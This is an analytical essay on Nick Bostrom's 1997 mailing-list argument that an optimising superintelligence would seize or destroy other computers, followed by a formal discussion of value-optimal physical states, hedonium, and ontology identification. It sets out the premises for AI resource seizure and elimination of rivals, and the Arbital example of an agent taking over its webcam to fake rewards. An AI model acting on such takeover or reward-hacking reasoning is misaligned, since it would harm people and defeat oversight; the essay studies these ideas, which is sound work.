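# Whether an Optimising Superintelligence Would Seize the Matter of Other Computers, and What a Value-Optimal Physical State Is

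## The claim, and the 1997 exchange in which it was made

A superintelligence is a system far better than the best humans at nearly every cognitive task, including planning and engineering. In *Re: Re: Goo prophylaxis*, a short message to an internet mailing list, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (1997) claimed that such a system would try to organise as much matter as possible in whatever way it thought most valuable. Strategic or ethical reasons aside, it would make no difference to the system whether the matter was untouched or another computer had already organised it in some less valuable way. A day later he concluded that the superintelligence would get rid of those other computers if it could.

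"Other computers" means any matter that another agent has already organised to process information, including rival AI systems and, by the argument's logic, brains.

The claim also contains an idea that doesn't depend on conquest. If a set of values ranks arrangements of matter, one arrangement may be best. Bostrom called this the "value-optimal physical state", meaning a physically attainable arrangement that no other attainable arrangement beats by those values. A critic's first question to him was whether anybody could work out what that arrangement is.

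### How the thread got there

The mailing list belonged to the Extropians, a group of transhumanist futurists centred in California. Goertzel (2000), in *The Extropian Creed*, portrayed them as wanting to advance every kind of technology as fast as possible and get rid of governments along the way. Their politics matters a little because some of the objections to Bostrom came directly from free-market economics.

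The discussion began with Bostrom (1997), *Hanson antiproliferation method?*, a message of 18 August that asked how best to deal with the spread of nuclear arms and other means of mass destruction. He was especially worried about molecular nanotechnology, a still hypothetical way of building things atom by atom with tiny machines, some of which could copy themselves. An early form of it might be enough to kill all intelligent life on Earth before anyone had settled much of space. Some people defended everybody's right to own a bomb, and he replied that one bomb can kill more than a million people and that probably more than one person in a million would use theirs. The only remedy he could offer was world government, and he asked whether anybody had a better one.

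By 24 August Bostrom was writing under a new subject line, "Goo prophylaxis". He used "grey goo" to mean nanomachines that cause indiscriminate destruction, and "prophylaxis" to mean finding a defence against them. The discussion soon turned to whether the first group with the technology would rule everyone else. Hal Finney, another regular on the list, predicted shifting war zones with fairly stable regions in between. Bostrom replied on 26 August that this assumed the first "nanopower" would not obtain world dominion, which he found very dubious. Yudkowsky (1997), in *Re: Goo prophylaxis*, took a similar view, writing that the technology could subdue an enemy within days, which gunpowder could never do.

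On 28 August a truck driver who posted as EvMick asked why a society with nanotechnology would want conquest. He wrote that the homeless people he met on the road had nothing he wanted, so he did not mug them. He argued that the traditional reasons for expansion were already disappearing and that better nanotechnology would eliminate them.

Bostrom's claim was his answer to this. He began with the stock reply from Malthus and Darwin, that there is always pressure to fill whatever space is available, but said he found such arguments weaker than many people do, at least for a world that has been through the transition to advanced technology. He preferred to picture one superintelligence with a goal. His argument needs only a single agent that acts on its values, rather than the many competitors and the time for selection that the Malthusian argument needs, so it could hold even after competition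 had ended.

Eric Watt Forste objected that this presumes a decision procedure for optimality (an algorithm that always halts with a correct yes or no), and said he had yet to run across one. Bostrom replied on 29 August that he was not sure what Forste meant. He took the superintelligence's values as given, whether a constructor had designed them in or they had arisen by accident. Translating them into a description of the best physical state "may or may not be trivial", he wrote, depending on the values. Whatever the values are, he argued, a superintelligence that holds them is more likely to make them real than one that does not. The superintelligence recognises this and "decides to junk the other computers in the universe, if it can", because they are "in the way" of its values. He made an exception, in brackets, for values that intrinsically involve something like respect for independent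 individuals.

### Terms

Both men used several ideas without defining them. A final value is something an agent wants for its own sake. An instrumental value is something it wants because it helps to get something else. In another message of 29 August, Bostrom gave the example of a curl of hair from a lost lover, which a person keeps for the memories and nostalgia it brings. If the person wants only those feelings, the curl has only instrumental value, and anything that produced the same feelings more efficiently could replace it. Someone who wants the curl itself, whether or not it brings those feelings, gives it final value.

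A value function assigns a number to each possible physical state or history, with higher numbers for those that are better by the agent's values. If an agent's only goal is more diamond, its value function could be the total mass of diamond in existence.

"A kilogram of diamond at room temperature" is a macro-level description, and an enormous number of particle arrangements fit it. A micro-level description specifies what each particle or smallest component is doing. Getting from the first to the second is fairly easy for diamond, because chemists know its crystal structure. But nobody knows which arrangements of atoms count as friendship, let alone which ones a system that values friendship would value most.

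### The argument in six premises

Bostrom wrote a few sentences on each of two days and never numbered his steps. Spelled out, the argument runs like this:

1. The superintelligence has fixed values, and these rank physical states.
2. More matter in the preferred arrangement is always better.
3. The values are indifferent to where matter came from and who holds it.
4. The system can know that its own use of the matter would be better, by its values, than the present use.
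5. Taking the matter costs less than it gains, also when the alternative is trade.
6. The system is able to take it.

Conclusion: it takes the matter, other computers included, and puts it into the arrangement it values more.

For any system that acts on its values, the conclusion follows almost immediately from the six premises, so nearly all of the disagreement is about them. Bostrom's own qualifications already cover some of the weak points. His "ethical reasons" are cases where premise 3 fails, his "strategic" reasons are mostly cases where premise 5 fails, and "if it can" is premise 6. He did not qualify premise 2, which is implicit in the words "as much matter as possible", or defend it in either message.

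EvMick had questioned this premise before anyone stated it. A society that already has what it wants gains nothing from taking more matter, however easy that would be.

Sandberg (1997), in *Re: Re: Goo prophylaxis*, objected to premise 3 within the day, asking what would happen if the superintelligence thought "natural" or "unchanged" systems good, perhaps on purely aesthetic grounds. Forste (1997), in *Goo prophylaxis*, disputed premises 4 and 5. He argued that an entity with complex values would find optimality hard to calculate and would probably spare computing hardware for fear of making things worse. He added that it could buy as much computing power as it could pay for, and he counted human attention and cognition among the things for sale.

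Carl Feynman also challenged premise 5, citing comparative advantage, the principle that two parties gain from trade when their relative costs differ, even if one of them is better at everything. Bostrom replied on 31 August with a cost-benefit analysis that strongly favoured destroying a rival who refuses to merge. Feynman had already addressed premise 6 in *Goo prophylaxis* (1997), arguing that nanotechnology would arrive in stages, each needing thousands of "genius-years" of work, so nobody would get from the beginning to the end alone and in secret. He added on 29 August that followers have the advantage of knowing roughly what works, so they skip the leader's dead ends.

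More objections came in September. Bishop (1997), in *Re: Goo prophylaxis:consensus*, wrote that colonising a new star system takes much less effort than obliterating every rival in an old one, and thought that the destroyed information would be lost for good. This objection mainly concerns premise 5. The day before, he had raised a doubt that bears on premise 1. Signals take so long to cross a very large mind that its parts may come to differ in will and outlook, and he judged a single superintelligence spanning several stars to be impossible. If he was right, a superintelligence that seized others' matter would not keep one fixed set of values for long. McCluskey (1997), in *Re: Goo prophylaxis:consensus*, disputed premise 6, arguing that an attacker who cannot reliably predict the outcome of a first strike may face powerful survivors with more reason to wipe it out.

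### What kind of claim it was

On 3 September, in *Goo prophylaxis:consensus*, Bostrom (1997) proposed four points on which he thought the list might have reached near consensus. The fourth was that a nanotech power without ethical motives would gain more than it lost by eliminating the competition or keeping it from arising, if it could.

Forste called the point "flat-out false" and Feynman "utterly" disagreed, while Curt Adams accepted it for two powers but not for several. Finney sided with Bostrom on the economics, but he had written the day before that most people given such power would not strike first, because killing innocent people all over the world conflicts with their ethical sense. His two opinions are compatible, because he thought that conquest would benefit an agent without scruples and that the likely first holders of such power would have scruples.

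Bostrom made the same distinction in his second attempt, on 4 September. The point did not mean that the first nanotech power *will* eliminate the competition, he explained, only that doing so would be rational in the absence of ethical motives. (He did add that he happened to think it rather likely. He also joked that the consensus he was after was that of the wise, defined as those who by and large agree with Mr. Bostrom.)

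The conditional claim is about what a system would do if it met certain conditions, and the forecast is that real systems will tend to meet them. An objection can apply to one and not the other. Sullivan (1997), in *Re: Goo prophylaxis:consensus*, remarked that a human in charge of the first nanopower would probably not want to wipe out all possible companionship. That is a fair reason to doubt the forecast for human rulers, but it doesn't affect the conditional, and it gives little reason to doubt the forecast for a superintelligence, which may not want company. The thread switched between "nanopower" and "superintelligence", mostly without noting the change. Bostrom counted any group with the same goals as one nanopower, even if it was made up of many nations.

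Both are factual claims. On 27 August, the day before the message about organising matter, Mark Grant had suggested that Bostrom was on the side of the Borg, the race in *Star Trek* that absorbs everyone it meets. Bostrom answered that he had sided with no one and was discussing what is likely to happen, not what would be nicest. This fits *Predictions from Philosophy* (Bostrom 1997), a paper he had drafted that April, which proposed a new type of philosophy whose aim is prediction. When Finney described an aggressive power spreading through the universe as a mindless plague, Bostrom agreed that this would be a very bad outcome and suggested that everybody willing to cooperate could be part of the dominant power.

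### Two reasons to take matter

A superintelligence might want somebody else's matter as raw material. If it values diamond, it could use the carbon in a rival's hardware to make more. This is the reason given in the message of 28 August, where the system wants the matter itself in a certain form. What the matter is doing now is irrelevant unless the system's values happen to favour that too.

A superintelligence might instead want the matter as a means, for energy, computing power or protection against enemies. A system whose only final value is the proof of one theorem might want a great deal of hardware for the search, even though it has no wish to turn a galaxy into anything for its own sake. Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with many different final values could share this kind of reason. In this case the present organisation of the matter is important, because a working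 computer is usually worth more than its atoms to an agent that wants to compute.

Forste was thinking of the instrumental case when he wrote that he saw existing hardware as a resource to use, not as raw material. He thought that building from scratch on a large scale is usually much less economical than starting with existing computers. If a system's goal is to make diamond, this argument only delays the destruction of a rival's computer, which is useful during planning and is a source of carbon afterwards. If the goal is computation, the argument is a good reason to leave the hardware intact, but not to leave it in the owner's hands. Finney made roughly this last point when he wrote that a conqueror would absorb the rival's resources and gain greater control over them. Forste replied that conquerors lose the minds of the conquered, which may be the most valuable part in an information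 economy.

Bostrom's phrase "in the way" fits either reason, and he mixed the two in his analysis of 31 August, counting both the extra resources and the safety from a future attack. The two reasons can justify taking different amounts of matter. If a system wants matter as material, the limit depends on premise 2, and if more is always better, the only limit is what the system can reach. If it wants matter as a means, it has no reason to take more once more no longer helps. That could happen early if its goal is modest, though a system that could never be sure it was safe might keep taking matter for a very long time.

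## What a value-optimal physical state is

Bostrom used the term "value-optimal physical state" for the best arrangement of the matter that a system takes as raw material, but he never defined it more closely. Formally, let S be the set of physical states that the system could bring about, and let V be its value function. A state s* in S is value-optimal if V(s*) ≥ V(s) for every s in S.

S, the set of states the system can bring about, depends on how much matter and energy the system can reach, how long it has, what the laws of nature permit and where it starts. A solid ball of diamond as wide as a galaxy is not in S for any system, because it would collapse under its own gravity. Other states are in S for some systems but not others, so two systems with the same values can have different optimal states.

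S also partly determines whether the system would seize other computers. If a rival can defend its hardware, S has no state in which that hardware has become diamond. If the system could win, but only after a fight that uses up a lot of resources, such states are in S but contain less diamond than if the rival had handed the matter over. S therefore already reflects premise 6 (ability), while premise 5 concerns how V ranks the attainable results of fighting, trading and leaving the rival alone.

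Only the order of the numbers matters for picking out the best state, but saying that one state is twice as good as another requires more than an order. *No Easy Eutopia* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025), an essay from the research organisation Forethought, uses gambles to make such comparisons. It sets human extinction at 0 and a "best feasible" future at 1. A future has a value of 0.6 if it is exactly as good as a gamble with a 60% chance of the best feasible future and a 40% chance of extinction. This works if the ranking of gambles is complete (any two can be compared) and transitive (if x beats y and y beats z, x beats z), and meets two further conditions on how it treats probabilities.

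### States and histories

Ranking states at a single moment leaves out anything that takes time, such as pleasure or computation. A frozen snapshot of a happy mind may be worth nothing to a hedonist. For values that depend on such processes, V should rank whole histories, meaning full sequences of states from now on.

Scoring the whole history instead of only the final state can change what the system does, even if its goal sounds the same. Suppose it owns one tonne of machinery that doubles every year and can turn into diamond at the end of any year, and everything stops after ten years. If V counts only the diamond in the final state, the system should wait until the end and make 1,024 tonnes. If V counts tonnes of diamond multiplied by the years they exist, converting after t years gives 2^t × (10 − t). The system should then convert after eight or nine years, which gives the maximum of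 512 tonne-years, because waiting until the end gives zero.

Histories can also contain losses that the final state doesn't show. If a system dismantles a person and later builds an exact copy, the final state may look as if nothing had happened, but a value function over histories can still count the death as a loss.

The distinction matters less if the laws of physics are deterministic. A complete description of every particle, including how it is moving, would then determine everything that happens afterwards, so one could rewrite any ranking of later histories as a ranking of initial states. A state in this sense would be more like a process already under way than a fixed arrangement of matter.

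### Existence and uniqueness

If S is finite and the ranking is complete and transitive, a best state exists. Suppose someone goes through the states one at a time, compares each with the best so far, and keeps the better one. Because the ranking is transitive, the last state kept is at least as good as every state discarded. Nobody could carry out this search for real matter, but that doesn't affect whether a best state exists.

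If there are infinitely many possible states, there may be no best one. This happens with the diamond machinery if it has no deadline and unlimited matter, and V counts only how much diamond the system ends up with. Converting after ten years gives 1,024 tonnes, after eleven years 2,048, and so on. Converting a year later always gives more, but a system that always waits never makes any diamond. Putting a ceiling on value doesn't solve this. If waiting n years gives a value of 1 − 1/n, the system can get as close to 1 as it likes but never reach it, though it loses very little by stopping after a thousand years.

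Physicists generally think that a region of limited size and energy can hold only a limited amount of information, so a real system with limited reach and time probably has a best state, or at least one so close to the best that the difference is negligible.

Cyclic preferences are worse because they can leave a system with no best state even when there are only three. If the system prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, it always prefers some other state to the one it is in. It could keep converting one state into the next forever, wasting a little energy each time.

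Even when a best state exists, there is usually more than one. For a diamond-maker, V stays the same if the whole heap of diamond is moved a metre to the left or a few atoms vibrate differently. "The" value-optimal physical state is therefore normally an enormous class of microstates that differ only in ways that don't affect V.

### When two states cannot be compared

Values may not always be comparable in the way numbers are. The economist Amartya Sen discussed this in *Reason and Justice* (2016), a lecture on ethical reasoning. In his terms, an option is optimal if it is at least as good as every other option, and maximal if no other option is better. If there are only two options and neither is at least as good as the other, both are maximal and neither is optimal.

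In Sen's example, Ashraf learns that terrorists plan to destroy the ancient city of Nineveh, with nobody in it, and to kill a thousand people elsewhere. He can stop only one of the attacks. After all the reasoning he can do, he may find neither outcome at least as good as the other, though he can still rank many other outcomes. He can judge, for example, that losing Nineveh is better than losing the whole of Syria. Sen thinks Ashraf can reasonably choose either outcome, since no available option is better, and that his inability to rank the two doesn't mean he has thought too little.

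Two outcomes that a chooser cannot rank need not be equal, as an example from Gray's lecture slides *Optimization and Maximization* helps show. The options are saving a life, winning a cash prize and winning a slightly larger cash prize, and the chooser cannot rank saving the life against either prize. If saving the life and winning the smaller prize were equal, winning the larger prize would be better than saving the life, and the chooser doesn't think it is. Saving the life and winning the larger prize are therefore both maximal, and no option is optimal.

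Bostrom's value-optimal state could be either maximal or optimal in Sen's sense. A state is maximal if no other attainable state is better. A state s* is optimal if V(s*) ≥ V(s) for every s in S, the set of attainable states. With a value function, the maximal states are also the optimal ones. Without one, a finite S still has at least one maximal state as long as the preferences contain no cycles, but there may be several that are neither better nor worse than each other nor equally good.

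A system whose values don't rank every pair of physical states won't necessarily seize other computers, but its values may not protect them either. For example, a system that values both diamond and knowledge may be unable to rank a universe in which a rival's archive survives against one with a few more tonnes of diamond. Its values then give it no reason either to dismantle the archive or to spare it.

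Greater intelligence may or may not fill such gaps. Buridan's ass starves between two haystacks because it can't work out which is better, a problem that more information would solve. Sen separates this from cases like Ashraf's, which more information would not resolve.

### Computronium, hedonium and utilitronium

Futurists have names for several kinds of optimal matter. Computronium is matter arranged for the most computation possible. The word had appeared in a headline in the journal *Science* by August 1991. When Leitl (1998) was asked on the Extropians list whether he had coined it, he replied with a passage from the physicist Norman Margolus. Margolus expected the most powerful large computers of the distant future to be crystalline arrays of identical elements, because identical elements are easier to control, design, build and test.

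Most agents would want computronium only as a means to another end, as would a system whose only goal is to prove one theorem. The Alignment Forum's entry *Computronium* extends this to many other goals, as long as more computing power still helps and building it doesn't use up what the goal needs. Only someone who valued intelligence for its own sake, as the entry suggests Yudkowsky did before 2001, would regard a universe of computronium as the best state.

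Carl Shulman introduced the word "hedonium" in *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?* (2012), a post on the blog Reflective Disequilibrium. He defined it as computronium optimised to produce the most pleasure per unit of energy, and he called the equivalent for pain "dolorium". For a utilitarian who adds up pleasure and subtracts pain, he argued, the value of a colonised galaxy is essentially the amount of hedonium times its yield, minus the amount of dolorium times its yield. All human and animal life on Earth would be negligible by comparison.

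Shulman's default guess was that the two yields are equal. A commenter suggested that pleasure may need more orderly states than pain and so require more resources. Shulman answered that evolution had tied pain to damage in animals, but a designer of artificial minds need not copy that. Simon Knutsson pointed out that the comparison excludes the resources needed to produce the optimised hardware and its software. His objection also matters for defining an optimum, because the material with the best yield per joule once it is running may be a poor use of resources if making it requires a very large amount of them.

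The Alignment Forum's entry *Utilitronium* defines this general term as "relatively homogeneous matter optimized for maximum utility", which would be paperclips for a system that maximises paperclips and hedonium for a hedonist. The EA Forum's entry *Hedonium* notes that people sometimes use the words "utilitronium" and "hedonium" interchangeably. A "utilitronium shockwave" is the conversion of all matter in the universe, spreading from its starting point at presumably close to the speed of light. This roughly illustrates Bostrom's 1997 claim, and the wave would convert any other computers in its path.

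### Is it one pattern repeated?

The word "homogeneous" in that definition assumes that matter in the best state has the same pattern everywhere. Whether it does depends on V. In a small example, a system has 100 units of matter and can put each into pattern A or pattern B.

If values are additive, say 10 for each unit of A and 7 for each unit of B, then each of the 100 units is worth more as A regardless of what the other 99 are, so the best state is all A.

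Suppose each further copy of a pattern adds less value than the last, so that a units of A and b units of B are together worth 10√a + 7√b. The hundredth unit of A adds only about 0.5, while the first unit of B adds 7. The system should keep moving matter from A to B until a little more of either would add the same value, which happens when 5/√a = 3.5/√b. Then a/b is (10/7)², or about 2.04, so about 67% of the matter goes to A and 33% to B.

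| Units of A | Units of B | Additive value | Value with diminishing returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 1,000 | 100 |
| 90 | 10 | 970 | 117 |
| 67 | 33 | 901 | 122 |
| 50 | 50 | 850 | 120 |
| 0 | 100 | 700 | 70 |

In the last column the peak is quite flat. An even split loses less than 2% of the best value, while leaving out B loses about 18%. If a rival owned 50 units of matter, all already in pattern B, the system would have a reason to leave about 33 of them as they are and rebuild the rest. But it would still want more matter, because with 200 units the best value rises to about 173. Valuing variety therefore doesn't stop a system from taking more matter, though having satiable values might.

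MacAskill and Moorhouse generalise the argument for repetition from additive views to any view on which, at large enough scales, each parcel of resources contributes independently to total value. They argue that on any such view one arrangement must be the most efficient (they think exact ties unlikely), and the best outcome contains as many copies of it as possible. The arrangement could be almost any size. Their examples are a planet that lasts for an epoch and a brief experience of bliss on a computer the size of a sugar cube.

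Local materials would complicate this, since the best thing to build from an iron-rich asteroid may not be the best thing to build from a cloud of hydrogen. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that the universe is roughly uniform at large scales, so local differences may matter little to a system with a very long reach.

The Alignment Forum's entry claims, without giving an argument, that for more complex values no homogeneous organisation of matter is optimal. This seems right at small scales but doubtful at large ones. Friendship takes at least two people, so a system that valued it would not fill the universe with copies of one solitary mind. But a system that valued friendship, art and discovery, and added up their worth city by city, would still find one best city and build copies of it. Copying one city would fail to be optimal only if the system also valued differences between cities.

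Many people value such differences. MacAskill and Moorhouse list the trade-off between similarity and diversity among the ways a rich and peaceful future could go badly wrong. If variety matters enough, a universe of identical lives could lose almost all its potential value even though each life is as good as possible.

### Many mild experiences or a few intense ones

Even hedonists may not want the most intense bliss that matter can support. In *The potatium shockwave*, Trammell (2019) argued that experiences have convex costs, meaning that each further improvement takes more resources than the one before. If so, self-replicating robots that spread out to make hedonium would produce more total welfare by creating a mix of mediocre experiences than by fully optimising each planet.

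This can happen in a simple example. Suppose an experience of intensity w uses 1 + w² units of resources, where the 1 is the amount needed to have a mind at all. With 100 units, the system can produce one experience of intensity just under 10, or fifty experiences of intensity 1, for a total of 50. Pleasure per unit of resources is w/(1 + w²), which is highest at w = 1, so the fifty mild experiences give the most total pleasure possible.

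Without the fixed overhead, an optimum exists only if experiences have a minimum possible intensity. Otherwise, the system could support 100/w² experiences of intensity w, and their total intensity, 100/w, would grow without limit as w approached zero.

Trammell's argument undermines the assumption that the optimum for a hedonist is universal ecstasy. It is compatible with Shulman's definition of hedonium as whatever gives the most pleasure per unit of energy, because that could turn out to be mild contentment. The optimum could also still be repetitive, since fifty copies of one mild experience would be as good as any other fifty experiences of the same intensity.

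The result depends on how V treats weak experiences. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that if V adds up all welfare, the ideal use of fixed resources might involve vast numbers of beings with comparatively low welfare. A "critical-level" view, which counts only the welfare above some threshold, could instead favour fewer beings with higher welfare. With a threshold of 1 in the toy example, the best intensity rises from 1 to about 2.4.

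Trammell added that the optimal quality generally rises over a finite horizon, because expansion through space brings diminishing returns. Presumably a planet that the robots reach late has little time left to produce anything, so it makes sense to put more effort into the planets they already have.

### Whether a second copy of a mind adds anything

If the pattern is a mind, the value of repeating it depends on whether a second copy adds anything. When two brains are in exactly the same conscious state, there may be two experiences or only one. Bostrom (2006), in *Quantity of experience*, called the first view Duplication and the second Unification. If Unification is true, a trillion identical copies of the happiest possible mind contain no more happiness than one, so a hedonist has no reason to make homogeneous hedonium.

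Bostrom defended Duplication. He asked the reader to imagine someone about to copy a brain in severe pain. Under Unification the copy adds no pain, so making it is not wrong, at least on hedonistic grounds. Bostrom found it far-fetched that torture could become less bad because an exact copy of the victim's brain state exists elsewhere. The problem gets worse if the universe is infinite, which he thought quite likely. Every possible human brain state would then almost certainly occur somewhere, so under Unification nobody could ever cause any new pain or pleasure.

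His second argument was from scientific evidence. We believe that the cosmic background radiation has a temperature of about 2.7 K because observers would get that reading far more often if it were correct than if the true temperature were 3.1 K. But suppose the universe is big enough to contain every possible observation, including the mistaken ones. If Unification were true, each distinct experience would count only once, so readings of 3.1 K would be as frequent as readings of 2.7 K, and our own reading would not be evidence for either temperature.

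The only explicit opinion Bostrom could find in the literature opposed his view that two identical brains have two streams of experience, one for each brain. Arnold Zuboff imagined two identical brains with identical inputs at opposite ends of an operating table. A surgeon swaps small matching parts until the brains have exchanged all their matter. Zuboff argued that if you are one of the brains, you never seem to move during the swaps, yet you end up at the other end of the table, so you must have been at both ends all along. Bostrom replied that, whatever this implies about personal identity, it is not an argument against two streams of experience.

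Bostrom's case seems fairly strong, but the ethical half relies on Unification having consequences that most people would reject, and a superintelligence might not reject them. If it valued only pleasure, accepted Unification and believed that the universe was infinite, it would think it could not add any pleasure and would have no reason to seize anything. In a finite universe, the same system could still add pleasure by making every copy slightly different, because Unification applies only to experiences that are exactly alike. The result would be nearly as uniform as ordinary hedonium.

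The paper also bears on how much matter an experience needs. Bostrom imagined running a conscious program on a computer made of copper wires, then splitting every wire lengthwise with insulation, so that one computer becomes two. He adjusts the power supply so that each half gets the current the whole had. The amount of copper is the same, but if Duplication is true, there are now two experiences. Doubling each basic component without splitting the larger circuit doesn't add an experience, because neither half can compute independently. A hedonist who wanted the most pleasure per kilogram would therefore build many thin, separate circuits and avoid redundant parts. Bostrom argued that some intermediate cases, with unreliable components or partly parallel circuits, contain a fractional number of experiences, so the numbers V adds up might not be whole.

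Duplication determines only the number of experiences, so V can still weight the thousandth identical experience less than the first, as the term 10√a does.

### How far the best use exceeds the others

In the example with two patterns, filling everything with the worse one still gave 70% of the best additive value. MacAskill and Moorhouse think the real gap is usually far larger. They call a future "mostly great" if its value is above 0.5 on their scale, and argue that on most plausible moral views only a narrow range of futures qualifies.

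One model treats value as a product of several factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity. A future that scores 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87 on six factors has an average score of 0.78, but the product is only 0.021 because one factor is close to zero. With five independent factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the expected product is about 0.03. In this model, a future better than three quarters of all futures scores 0.034, and one at the 99.9th percentile scores about 0.48.

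MacAskill and Moorhouse also argue that value per unit of resources probably has a fat-tailed distribution, in which a few uses are far better than nearly all the rest. Wealth, city sizes and scientific citations have this shape, and experiences may too. In one survey, more than half of respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that even someone who is unsure whether the tail is fat should have fat-tailed expectations. They suspect that the vast majority of possible uses of resources have essentially no value.

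None of this measures how much better an optimal state would be than a very good one. The survey covers only human brains and relies on people's memories of their own feelings. The product model draws every factor at random, whereas a superintelligence would optimise the factors as far as it could. The claim also doesn't fit every value function. If a system values only the amount of diamond, turning 95% of its matter into diamond achieves 95% of the possible value, so no other arrangement could be a thousand times better.

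If value is additive, inefficient use of resources and unused matter are both permanent losses. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the affectable universe contains 20 billion galaxies, so on this view an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve about one part in 20 billion of the possible value. If value has an upper limit, a system can make up for inefficiency by using more matter. But they calculate that, if such a view counts goods and bads separately, using as little as one unit of resources in 10²² for something bad can keep a future from being mostly great.

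A large gap would put the other computers at greater risk. Nobody built a rival's hardware to suit the superintelligence's values, so if nearly all uses of matter are almost worthless by those values, the rival's present use almost certainly is too, and the system would lose almost nothing by dismantling it. The gain is less certain, because in the product model a conversion that got a single factor badly wrong would also be nearly worthless.

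## Turning values into descriptions of matter

Bostrom told Forste that translating values into a micro-level description of the best state might or might not be trivial, but he gave no examples. The difficulty depends on the goal and can have three sources. First, physics limits which arrangements are possible. Second, concepts can be too vague for anyone to recognise the valued thing in an arrangement of particles. Third, all the facts and definitions sometimes leave several answers open, and only a choice among values can decide between them.

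### From diamonds to a good life

Five goals, roughly from easy to hard, show how the mix changes:

| Goal | Physics | Concepts | Choices among values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond | Which crystals are stable and how to make them | What counts as a carbon atom and as a bond | Whether rare isotopes count, and whether it matters how long a crystal lasts |
| Paperclips | Which materials are springy enough | Whether a paperclip is a shape or a thing that holds paper | Whether a clip too small to use is worth anything |
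| Computation | Limits on speed, energy and heat | When a physical process carries out a given computation | Which computations are worth running |
| Pleasure | What happens in a brain that feels it | What pleasure is and what else could have it | How to weigh intensity, number and pain |
| A good life | What bodies, minds and societies need | What friendship, freedom and achievement are | Which goods belong on the list and how much each weighs |

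Yudkowsky (2015), in *Diamond maximizer*, used diamond for a thought experiment because it is about as clear as a goal can be. A carbon atom counts as diamond while it is bonded to exactly four other carbon atoms, and the value of a history is the total time that carbon atoms spend in that state. Any nucleus with six protons counts as carbon, regardless of its number of neutrons. Yudkowsky left the exact meaning of "bonded" to the reader, but physics settles nearly everything else. Atoms on the surface of a crystal have fewer than four carbon neighbours and don't count, so a system with this goal should make one large crystal rather than the same mass of diamond dust.

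The physical description of an ideal paperclip depends on whether the system values the clip's shape or its function. If only the shape matters, the best clips are probably the smallest wire loops that hold together, which would be far too small for any sheet of paper. If a clip has to be able to hold paper, the description must also include paper of a certain thickness, and perhaps a hand to push the clip on. A commenter on *A Test Suite for Concepts*, a blog post of June 2026, had a similar worry about chairs. Stools, rocking chairs and airplane seats vary a lot physically, but they share the function of seating one person.

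A computation is a causal structure in which certain states lead to certain others, and silicon chips, neurons or water valves could all have that structure. It is hard to decide when a physical process counts as running a given program. If a process counted whenever somebody could label its successive states with the program's successive steps, almost any rock would already be running the program, and the system would have nothing to build. A stricter rule might require that the parts cause each other's changes in the way the program specifies, and that they would still do so if the input were different.

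Physics is least helpful for defining a good life. Two people who knew every physical fact could still disagree about whether a short, brilliant life is better than a long, calm one. If Forste was right that values which are easy to translate into physical terms lose out in competition, the values to worry about are the ones that are hard to translate.

### One property, many arrangements

Philosophers call a property multiply realisable if physically different things can have it. Diamond is an extreme case. A one-milligram crystal contains about 5 × 10¹⁹ atoms. If each atom can be either carbon-12 or carbon-13, the same lattice allows 2^(5 × 10¹⁹) arrangements, a number with about 15 billion billion digits. All of them are equally good by Yudkowsky's definition for as long as they last.

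This makes the system's task easier. Any arrangement in the class will do, so the system can make the one that takes the fewest resources and doesn't have to choose a position for every particle in advance. It needs a test for whether a given micro-level description belongs to the class.

People disagree about which arrangements of matter count as pleasure. A silicon device that goes through the same steps as a happy brain may also feel pleasure, or perhaps only the brain does, and a complete list of particle positions wouldn't settle the question.

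One could try to define value directly on a full description of the universe, without using the concepts. The blog post *Depth-based supercontroller objectives, take 2* does this with "logical depth", which is roughly the time needed to compute a description from a program close to the shortest that produces it. The machine would maximise the depth of the universe minus its depth when the computation is given a description of humanity at the start. This was meant to favour futures in which human life continues.

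One commenter expected some micro-scale property like temperature to dominate the result, as it does with physical entropy. Another thought the machine would scramble the description of humanity over and over. The author replied to the first that the description of humanity would bring in the higher-level features. But it would also bring in everything else about humanity, and nothing in the formula distinguishes the features people value from the rest.

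### A diamond-maker whose physics changes

Yudkowsky's definition assumes that protons, neutrons and electrons exist. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, a page on an AI alignment website, describes what could happen if the builders of a diamond-maker knew about atoms but not their parts. An agent's ontology is the set of basic things and states in its model of the world.

The example starts from AIXI, an idealised agent with unlimited computing power. AIXI considers every computable hypothesis about how its actions lead to its sensations and rewards. Each hypothesis is a program that predicts, say, the next bits from a webcam. The best of these programs may contain an excellent model of the world, but there is no general rule for finding the diamonds in it. Rewarding the agent for seeing pictures of diamonds doesn't help, because it could take control of the webcam and show itself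 those pictures.

So the builders restrict the agent to hypotheses in which the universe consists entirely of classical atoms. A carbon atom is an object of type 6 with a list of the atoms it is bonded to, and the value function counts the 6s that have exactly four 6s on their list. This works in any universe made of such atoms, but ours is quantum. When the agent sees the results of quantum experiments, the simplest hypothesis it can consider is that an enormous computer made of classical atoms is simulating quantum physics and controlling the webcam. The agent then tries to increase the amount of diamond in the imagined universe outside the simulation, and it is unclear what it would do with actual carbon.

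Premise 1 fails here even though the agent has fixed values that rank states, because those are states of a model rather than of the actual world.

A sensible agent would conclude that carbon atoms had been nuclei with six protons all along, and carry on making diamond. Arbital calls this step "utility rebinding". Building in today's physics would avoid the failure in the example, but physicists have known about quantum fields for only about a century and may yet find something more fundamental. A real system would probably face the problem much sooner, because it would find better ways to represent diamonds long before it overturned physics.

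Rebinding can also raise questions that the old values don't settle. Carbon-14 forms the same bonds as ordinary carbon but has two extra neutrons. An agent that thought atoms had no parts has no view on whether it counts as carbon. Yudkowsky includes it by stipulating "any number of neutrons", though it would still be a poor choice of material, because it slowly decays into nitrogen and he counts the time spent bonded. Arbital compares the question about carbon-14 to asking whether a chimpanzee is a person, once we know that minds have parts and that chimpanzees have some of them. Biologists can find out which parts chimpanzees have, but how much to care about them is a choice among values.

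A commenter on the page objected that the toy example creates the difficulty, though they granted that getting agents to care about things in the world is a real problem. In practice, they argued, nobody would write a model of the world by hand and point to the diamonds in it. A system that had learned what a word refers to could use the same kind of learning to find the referent again under a new theory. This seems right, and it makes a complete breakdown like the one in the example less likely for a system that learns its concepts. But no amount of experience with ordinary diamonds would settle whether carbon-14 should count.

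### Carrying a value function to a new model

*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) gives a candidate formula for rebinding in very small models, so the claim on Arbital's page that nobody has one is slightly too strong.

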